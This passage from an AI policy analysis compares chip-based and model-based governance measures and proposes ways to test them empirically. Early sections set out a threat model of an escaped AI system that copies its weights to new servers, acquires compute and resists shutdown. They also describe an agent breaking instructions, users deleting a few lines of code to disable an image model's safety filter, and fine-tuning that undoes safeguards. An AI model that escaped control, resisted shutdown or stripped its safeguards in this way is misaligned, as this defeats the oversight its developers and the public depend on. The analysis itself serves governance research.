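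### An agent acting outside its instructions

A developer usually wants to stop its AI agent from breaking instructions, and usually has the model's weights. It can train the model differently, limit which files and accounts the agent may use, and run the agent in a sandbox. Cutting compute is a poor remedy because the problem involves the agent's behaviour, not only its capability.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari looks for hardware equivalents of twenty ways to govern models in use. Agent permissions and sandboxes have none, because a chip carries out the same kinds of operation whether an agent deletes the right file or the wrong one. An emergency stop does have an equivalent, since an operator could halt either the model or the chips that run it.

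Compute-focused interventions become more important if an agent escapes from its developer. Barnett considers future systems that could acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and resist being shut down. The developer's permissions would no longer limit a copy running on someone else's machines, but a cloud company that checked its customers might refuse to host it. These checks would have to be in place before the escape, and they would not help with copies on hijacked private computers.

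### Abusive images from small models

Of these cases, compute controls do worst with image generators that run on a home computer. These models are far below the frontier, and restricting the chips they need would mean restricting ordinary consumer hardware, so K would be enormous.

Model-focused measures can help before release, but their effect depends heavily on how the developer applies them. Anderljung and Hazell report that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a few lines of code. For version 2.0, the developer removed explicit images from the training data, so that disabling a filter would make less explicit content available. But the older versions remained available.

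Hosted services can filter requests for images, but the wording of a request doesn't always indicate what the image will show. A filter for violence may miss a request for a horse lying in red liquid, while a filter for nudity may block a question about swimming the breaststroke. Anderljung and Hazell therefore also suggest invisible watermarks, which help social media companies find and remove generated images.

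For some tools, these errors hardly matter. DeepNude was an application designed to remove people's clothing in photographs. The harm of such a tool exceeds its legitimate value, so even a complete ban would pass Anderljung and Hazell's test. Enforcing a ban against people who already have copies depends on the law and on the platforms where they share the images.

### An agreed slowdown of AI research by AI

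*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that AI companies divide their compute between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. AI can increasingly do some of the research itself, and governments that feared this might agree to slow it together. Compute-focused interventions suit such an agreement because the danger is broad and begins with the most advanced models. Each government also needs evidence that the others are complying, and inspectors can count chips and audit data centres.

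Gan examines a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and all training would take place in audited clusters. Gan asks how long each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed development.

The answer gets worse during the pause even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.74. As the time for a response shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. That happens when the response time falls below 6.89 months:

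| Version of the agreement | Last month in which both countries gain from it |
|---|---|
| Basic scenario | 18.9 |
| With matched and verified safety research | 25.5 |
| With monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| With monitoring at twice the cost | Never worthwhile |

None of these versions comes close to the 60 months that Plan A requires. The dates depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain or lose, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more persuasive than the numbers, and it suggests also having the countries stop adding AI chips, so that a secret advance would not get steadily faster during the pause.

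Chip counts are not enough once AI models can do research well. Barnett points out that such a model could rapidly improve algorithms just by running, with no large training run for inspectors to find. Serving customers and using AI to do research both count as inference, so inspectors would need to know which model the chips were running and for what purpose. Governments would also need capability tests to decide when to begin the pause. Ideally, the pause would start before anyone had trained a model that could automate the research, because it might be impossible to verify that the model had been deleted.

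### Complements and substitutes

Two measures are complements if having one makes the other more valuable. Compute records and model evaluations are often complements, because the records help testers decide which models to examine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers train 1,000 new models a year, that ten are dangerous, and that a government can test 20. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.2 dangerous models a year on average. If it uses compute records to identify the 50 models with the largest training runs, eight of which are dangerous, and tests 20 of those at random, it will find an average of 3.2, or 16 times as many. It would still miss the two dangerous models outside the top 50, so it should keep some tests for smaller models that look suspicious for other reasons.

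Measures can also complement each other when they close different routes to the same capability, such as the rented chips and the distillation alleged in the dispute over Kimi K3. Each measure might achieve little alone, but together they could cause a serious delay.

Measures are substitutes when either would stop the same attack. Suppose cloud customer checks alone would prevent 50% of a certain kind of attack and safeguards alone would prevent 60%. If they work independently, 20% of the attacks still succeed when both are in place. Adding safeguards therefore prevents another 30% of the attacks rather than 60%. If the safeguards also block a lot of legitimate work, the smaller gain may not justify them.

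Ansari finds nine measures on the use of models that do roughly the same job as a measure on hardware. Examples include checking who a customer is and recording how much computing they use. In principle, a regulator can choose either the measure on use or the one on hardware. This works only if the activity happens mainly at the stage the regulator has chosen and developers can't easily replace training compute with inference compute. Reasoning models have weakened the second assumption, so checking only large training customers may no longer be enough.

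Three other measures on model use need hardware evidence to work. A rule that a model may run only in certain countries, for example, depends on knowing where the chips are. If operators can lie about the chips' location, the rule will mostly restrain those who were already willing to comply.

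## How the comparison could be tested

The two worked comparisons in the previous section use invented numbers. To replace these with real data, researchers would need to know how the same people behave under a compute-focused intervention and under a model-focused one, but nobody can observe both.

### The quantity to estimate

In the notation introduced earlier, the quantity is:

Δ = E[Y | do(compute measure)] − E[Y | do(model measure)]

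Here Y is a specific harm or capability, for named actors over a set period, and E means the average. The two measures must cost the same. For example, Y could be the number of months by which Chinese developers trail American ones on hacking tasks at the end of 2028. The compute measure could be stricter control of chip rental, at a cost of $1 billion a year, and the model measure could be preventing distillation and the theft of weights, at the same cost. If Δ is 2, controlling rental leaves the Chinese developers two months further behind than protecting the models does.

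The cost of an intervention has to include lost sales and blocked legitimate work as well as officials' salaries. Comparing interventions at equal budgets is better than dividing each effect by its cost, because effects may not grow in proportion to spending. If a $10 billion rule causes a five-month delay and a $2 billion programme causes a two-month delay, the programme causes twice as much delay per dollar, but five such programmes might not cause a ten-month delay.

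Real events usually let us estimate only one of the two effects needed to calculate Δ. The November 2026 rule on chip rental allows a comparison between a compute measure and no measure, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models allows one between a model measure and no measure. Subtracting one result from the other is meaningful only if both cover the same outcome, actors and period, which these two don't. Subtraction also increases the uncertainty. If two independent estimates each have a standard error of 1.5 months, the standard error of their difference is about 2.1 months.

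### Difference-in-differences around the November rule

The November rule should affect Chinese developers that rent many chips abroad much more than those that use chips inside China. Both groups face the same Chinese regulations and domestic market, so the second group is a better comparison group than American companies.

Suppose the renters were six months behind the frontier before the rule and nine months behind a year later, while the others went from eight months behind to nine. The renters fell three months further behind and the others fell one, so the estimated effect of the rule is a two-month delay.

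A researcher can express a lag in months by finding the date when a leading American model first reached the same score. Government testers already produce suitable scores. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few for a precise measurement, since one success is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which is appropriate here because the lag should reflect capability.

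Useful results are unlikely before the second half of 2027, because developers will have done much of the training for models released in early 2027 before the rule took effect. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that some chips already in transit could still arrive under the old rules until 21 December 2026. Existing data centres have until February to get licences, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) expects the government to be open to granting some. A researcher should therefore check whether the renters lost compute. If they didn't, an unchanged lag would show only that the rule failed to restrict compute, not whether compute matters.

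The design depends most on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that without the rule, both groups' lags would have changed by the same amount. The assumption could fail if the renters are the richest and most ambitious developers, who might have been gaining on the others anyway. Quarterly scores from 2025 and 2026 would show whether the groups' lags had changed in parallel before the rule, but the lags might still have diverged afterwards even without it.

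*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) applies this method to a related policy, the Entity List, which names firms that need a licence for almost any American technology. It compares listed and unlisted Chinese firms between 2012 and 2024, and estimates that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. The government doesn't list firms at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The data also don't show whether listed firms moved business to new companies, which would make their losses look larger than they were.

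The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of comparison group. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* counts forks, which are copies of a software project that developers make to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. This suggests that interest in open models grew faster in China, but it doesn't show whether Chinese models became better or worse. New Chinese models released at about the same time could also have attracted developers.

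### An interrupted time series around the June order

The June order removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer at once, so no unaffected group of customers exists. An interrupted time series uses the past as the comparison instead. The simplest version is:

Y = a + bt + cD

Here t is the day, D is 1 while the order is in force and 0 otherwise, and Y could be the number of harmful requests that models answer. The term bt is the existing trend, and c is the effect of the order. Because the government lifted the order after 18 days, researchers can also check whether Y returned to its earlier trend.

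Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, shows how hard this is in practice. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives the following weekly figures. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
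| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

According to the article, Zhipu AI's GLM models took most of the share that Anthropic lost. GLM's share rose to 6.7% by the end of June, but the daily figures make it doubtful that the order caused this. On 13, 14 and 15 June, the first three days without Fable 5, GLM's traffic was between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion, although two of those days fell on a weekend. It reached 262 billion on 16 June, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2. The new model therefore probably attracted many of these users, although some may have tried it because Fable 5 was gone. Anthropic's traffic at the end of June was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

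The data also have faults. The article puts GLM's share at 0% in the first two weeks, but 63 billion tokens a day would be nearly 2% of the first week's total.

An interrupted time series gives the wrong answer if something else changes the trend at the same moment, as GLM-5.2 may have done. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, too short to establish a trend. The effect of its return is also hard to isolate. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that customers of the large cloud companies waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers. Anthropic also introduced a weekly usage limit and new billing terms. OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 fell in the same weeks, so it could also have changed the trend.

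Account records would be much more informative. OpenRouter could follow the accounts that used Fable 5 before the order, sort their later requests into harmful and harmless ones, and count how many of each another model answered. If 80% of the harmful requests got an equally useful answer from another model, the order stopped at most 20% of them. But a person who switched to a downloaded model would disappear from the records, and the order would appear to have stopped their requests.

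Counting attacks directly would avoid that problem, but serious attacks are rare. Suppose attackers using AI carry out an average of ten every 18 days. Even if researchers knew this average exactly, the count would have to fall to three before they could rule out chance at the usual 5% level. An order that covers one company's newest models is unlikely to reduce attacks that much.

### Bunching below legal thresholds

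When a law imposes duties above a certain line, some people stay just below it. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes a kink, where a rule changes the cost of each additional unit, from a notch, where the total cost jumps. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California is a notch, because a developer that crosses it acquires several duties at once. If developers want to avoid those duties, researchers should find more models than expected just below 10²⁶ FLOP and fewer than expected just above it.

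The comparison group is the models far from the threshold. A researcher fits a smooth curve to them and uses it to estimate how many models would have been near the threshold without the law.

Bunching is more convincing evidence of a law's effect if it moves when the law changes. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) describes a Chinese health-insurance scheme with a yearly reimbursement ceiling that rose from 600 yuan in 2011 to 800 yuan in 2012. Patients' spending clustered at the ceiling in both years. In another scheme, with far higher ceilings, spending didn't cluster at either amount. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP and a cluster of models moved with it, the law would be the obvious explanation.

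*Searching for Smurfs* (2023), which looks for money launderers who keep their transactions below the amounts that trigger bank alerts, sets out two assumptions behind such tests. People must move in only one direction and within a limited range, and the curve would have to be smooth without the threshold. Smoothness is the more doubtful assumption for AI, because developers may buy similar clusters and so use similar amounts of compute.

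Outsiders also have to estimate training compute. If their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶, which would make any cluster harder to detect. Developers could report exact figures confidentially, but those below the threshold have no duty to do so.

There may be too few models for this test in any case. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, which leaves 84 in between. If those 84 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about eight would use between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers would have to find 15 in that range for the excess to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

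Bunching in training compute reveals avoidance of threshold laws, which combine compute-focused and model-focused interventions, so it provides little evidence about chip controls or safeguards on their own. Researchers could use the same method to test the November rule more directly by looking for data centres that provide Chinese customers with just under 12 million TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could collect the necessary records. Because the rule counts linked data centres together, researchers would have to add up their capacity before looking for bunching.

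### A factorial experiment with small models

In a factorial experiment, researchers vary two causes at once and try every combination. They could train small models at four levels of compute, from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP in tenfold steps, with and without a safeguard. With five runs per combination, each from different random starting weights, they would train 40 models using about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total. At the speed assumed in the earlier worked example, 100 H100s could do this in about a month.

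The safeguard could combine filtered training data with training to refuse. The Deep Ignorance experiments described earlier tested filtering, but at only one model size, so they couldn't show whether its effect depends on compute. To avoid creating dangerous models, the researchers could filter out a harmless specialist subject and treat it as if it were dangerous. They would then measure three outcomes:

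- The capability score is the share of tasks in the restricted subject that a model completes when testers do their best to get answers.
- The refusal rate is the share of restricted requests that a model declines in ordinary use, alongside the share of permitted requests that it declines by mistake.
- Recovery is the number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to reach 90% of the capability of an otherwise identical model without the safeguard.

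These invented capability scores show how to read the results. The last column gives the scores after an attacker has fine-tuned the safeguarded models for a fixed number of steps.

| Training compute | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | With the safeguard, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 10²² FLOP | 60% | 20% | 55% |

The main effect of compute is its average effect across models with and without the safeguard. Here, cutting compute by a factor of 100 lowers the score by 40 points without the safeguard and by 10 with it, an average of 25. The main effect of the safeguard is also 25 points, because it lowers the score by 10 in the small models and by 40 in the large ones. The two measures would therefore rank equally on main effects alone.

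The interaction is the difference between 40 and 10, or 30 points. Each measure achieves much less once the other is in place, so they are substitutes in this example. If the interaction were zero, their effects would add up. If the safeguard worked less well in larger models, the interaction would have the opposite sign, and limiting compute would also make the safeguard more effective.

Fine-tuning changes the ranking because it reduces the safeguard's effect to only five points, while the cut in compute still lowers the score by 40 points in both the unprotected models and the fine-tuned ones. This assumes that fine-tuning doesn't improve the unprotected models. Compute limits would then work much better against someone who holds the weights, though the safeguard could still be worthwhile on a hosted model.

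For refusals, the main effect of the safeguard would show how much the training changes ordinary behaviour, and the main effect of compute would show whether larger models refuse more reliably. Because the safeguard has two parts, the experiment wouldn't show which one worked. Varying the parts separately would double the number of models.

Training every model with the same recipe would avoid much of the variation in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same company.

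An experiment on small models can't test abilities that appear only at larger scale. If no model in the experiment can break into a network, every combination scores zero and the safeguard appears useless. The largest models would also have 50,000 times less training compute than the run in the worked example, so they couldn't show whether a frontier model would work out the filtered knowledge for itself. The experiment can estimate the effects of compute and safeguards, but not how developers would respond to a policy, because the experimenters decide how much compute each model gets. A real developer who loses chips may look for better methods, rent compute elsewhere or distil a rival's model.

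### War games and forecasting tournaments

Governments can't wait for several AI catastrophes before comparing policies. War games let people act out decisions no one has yet faced, and forecasting tournaments collect probability estimates for possible future events.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and AI companies. The facilitators observed that races between players were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These are impressions, and the games weren't designed to compare policies. To compare them, organisers could randomly give some teams strong chip controls and others strong model safeguards, with equal budgets, and count how often each group's games end in catastrophe. The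 results would still depend on the designers' assumptions about algorithms, smuggling and jailbreaks, so war games are better for revealing unexpected moves than for estimating Δ.

Forecasting tournaments produce numerical estimates of risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade each other, yet the two groups' views hardly converged. Nobody can score these forecasts for decades, so they don't show which group is right.

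A tournament would be more useful if it covered nearer events under different policies. For example, forecasters could estimate how likely a Chinese open-weight model is to complete the 32-step network attack in at least six of ten attempts by the end of 2027 if the November rule stays in force, and how likely if BIS repeals it. Suppose they answer 60% and 70%. The rule doesn't necessarily account for the ten-point difference, because BIS may be more likely to repeal a rule that has already failed. It would be better to ask about a court striking down the rule on procedural grounds, since such a ruling should have little to do with Chinese progress. Organisers could then score the forecasts made for whichever decision the court reached.

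### How large an effect researchers could detect

A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a comparison of two equal groups, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n)

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The standard deviation s measures how much developers in the same group differ, and n is the number of developers in each group.

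Suppose researchers find eight Chinese developers that rent compute abroad and eight that don't, and capability lags within each group have a standard deviation of three months. The smallest detectable difference is then 2.8 × 3 × √(2/8), or 4.2 months. Correcting for the small samples raises it to about 4.5. Researchers would need 36 developers in each group to detect a two-month difference and 142 to detect a one-month difference, but there are not that many serious developers.

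The AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag on hacking tasks, described earlier, fell by about 2.5 months. A study with eight developers in each group would probably miss a change of that size.

Measuring each developer before and after the rule can help, because it removes lasting differences between companies. If the correlation between the two measurements is 0.8, the standard deviation of the change is 3 × √(2 × 0.2), or 1.9 months, and the smallest detectable effect falls to about 2.7 months. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting the earlier measurement adds more noise than it removes.

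Failing to find a significant effect wouldn't show that the rule did nothing. If the simple comparison of eight with eight found a one-month difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 4 months. That range would be consistent with a rule that helped Chinese developers slightly, had no effect, or delayed them by most of the present gap.

The June order is even harder to study because it affected only one developer. Albertson and colleagues use permutation tests for small groups of listed firms. In such a test, researchers pretend that other firms received the treatment and check how often those firms show an equally large change. If researchers compared Anthropic with 15 other companies, it would have the largest change by chance one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time, so the study could not reach 5% significance.

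### Spillovers, anticipation, secrecy and other policies

A spillover occurs when a policy also affects the comparison group. Developers that lose access to chips in Malaysia may rent more in China, which would raise prices for everyone there. If the rule slowed these renters by three months and higher prices slowed the other developers by one month, difference-in-differences would give an estimate of two months. Tracking rental prices in China would help researchers notice this. Controls can also prompt research. Albertson and colleagues cite a study in which Chinese firms exposed to a 2007 American export rule raised their research spending by roughly 50%. If the renters develop better methods and publish them, the comparison group benefits too.

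People who expect a policy may change their behavior before it takes effect, which can make that period a poor baseline. Morrison Foerster describes some parts of the November rule as generally expected. Renters may have hurried to finish training runs in the autumn of 2026, which would make their models look unusually good just before the rule and unusually poor afterwards. Researchers could use the spring of 2026 as the baseline instead, although some developers may have expected a rule even then. The June order is less affected by this problem because Anthropic's customers had almost no warning.

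Secrecy makes it hard to put developers in the right group. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its database covers only 10–20% of China's AI computing performance, and suggests that American controls may have encouraged Chinese owners to become more secretive. Suppose a fifth of the developers classed as renters don't rent abroad, and a fifth of the others do. A true effect of four months would then appear as 4 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 2.4 months, which is below what the study could detect. BIS could reduce these errors by giving researchers confidential access to licence applications, but operators that evade the rule won't file any.

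Other policies that begin at the same time can produce the same pattern as the policy under study. The rental rule took effect on the same day as the new licence requirements for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries, and Malaysia was planning its own disclosure duty for data centres. Researchers could compare developers that rented in those five countries with developers that rented elsewhere, since the rental rule applies to both. But there are only eight renters, so each group might contain four, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to about six months.

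If researchers published the list of developers, the outcome to be measured and the analysis plan before the results were known, they would at least be unable to choose whichever comparison favoured their side. A sensible deadline would be February 2027, when existing data centres need their licences.

### Predictions that would separate the positions

The table states some of the disagreements as predictions. The cut-offs are illustrative, and a result between them would favour neither side. The "compute first" side expects chip controls to cause lasting delays and safeguards to fail against determined users. The "model first" side expects better methods to offset the chip controls and safeguards to keep improving. People who would act on organisations and uses can side with either on most rows, but they should agree with the compute-first side on the last row, because they doubt that developers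 can keep dangerous capabilities contained.

| Measure | Date | Compute first predicts | Model first predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional lag on hacking tasks among Chinese developers that rented abroad, compared with those that didn't | End of 2027 | At least 4 months | Less than 1 month |
| Lag of the best open-weight models behind closed ones on hacking tasks | End of 2027 | At least 10 months | At most 7 months |
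| Extra cost of renting Nvidia B300 servers in China, compared with American prices | June 2028 | Above 100% | Below 50% |
| Models trained with between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | About 8, so no sign of avoidance | At least 15 |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak in the best-protected hosted model | End of 2027 | Under 10 hours | Over 40 hours |
| Fine-tuning needed to undo the safeguard in the factorial experiment | End of 2027 | Falls as training compute rises | Stays the same or rises |
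| Share of documented serious AI-assisted attacks that use open-weight models | During 2028 | More than half | Less than a quarter |
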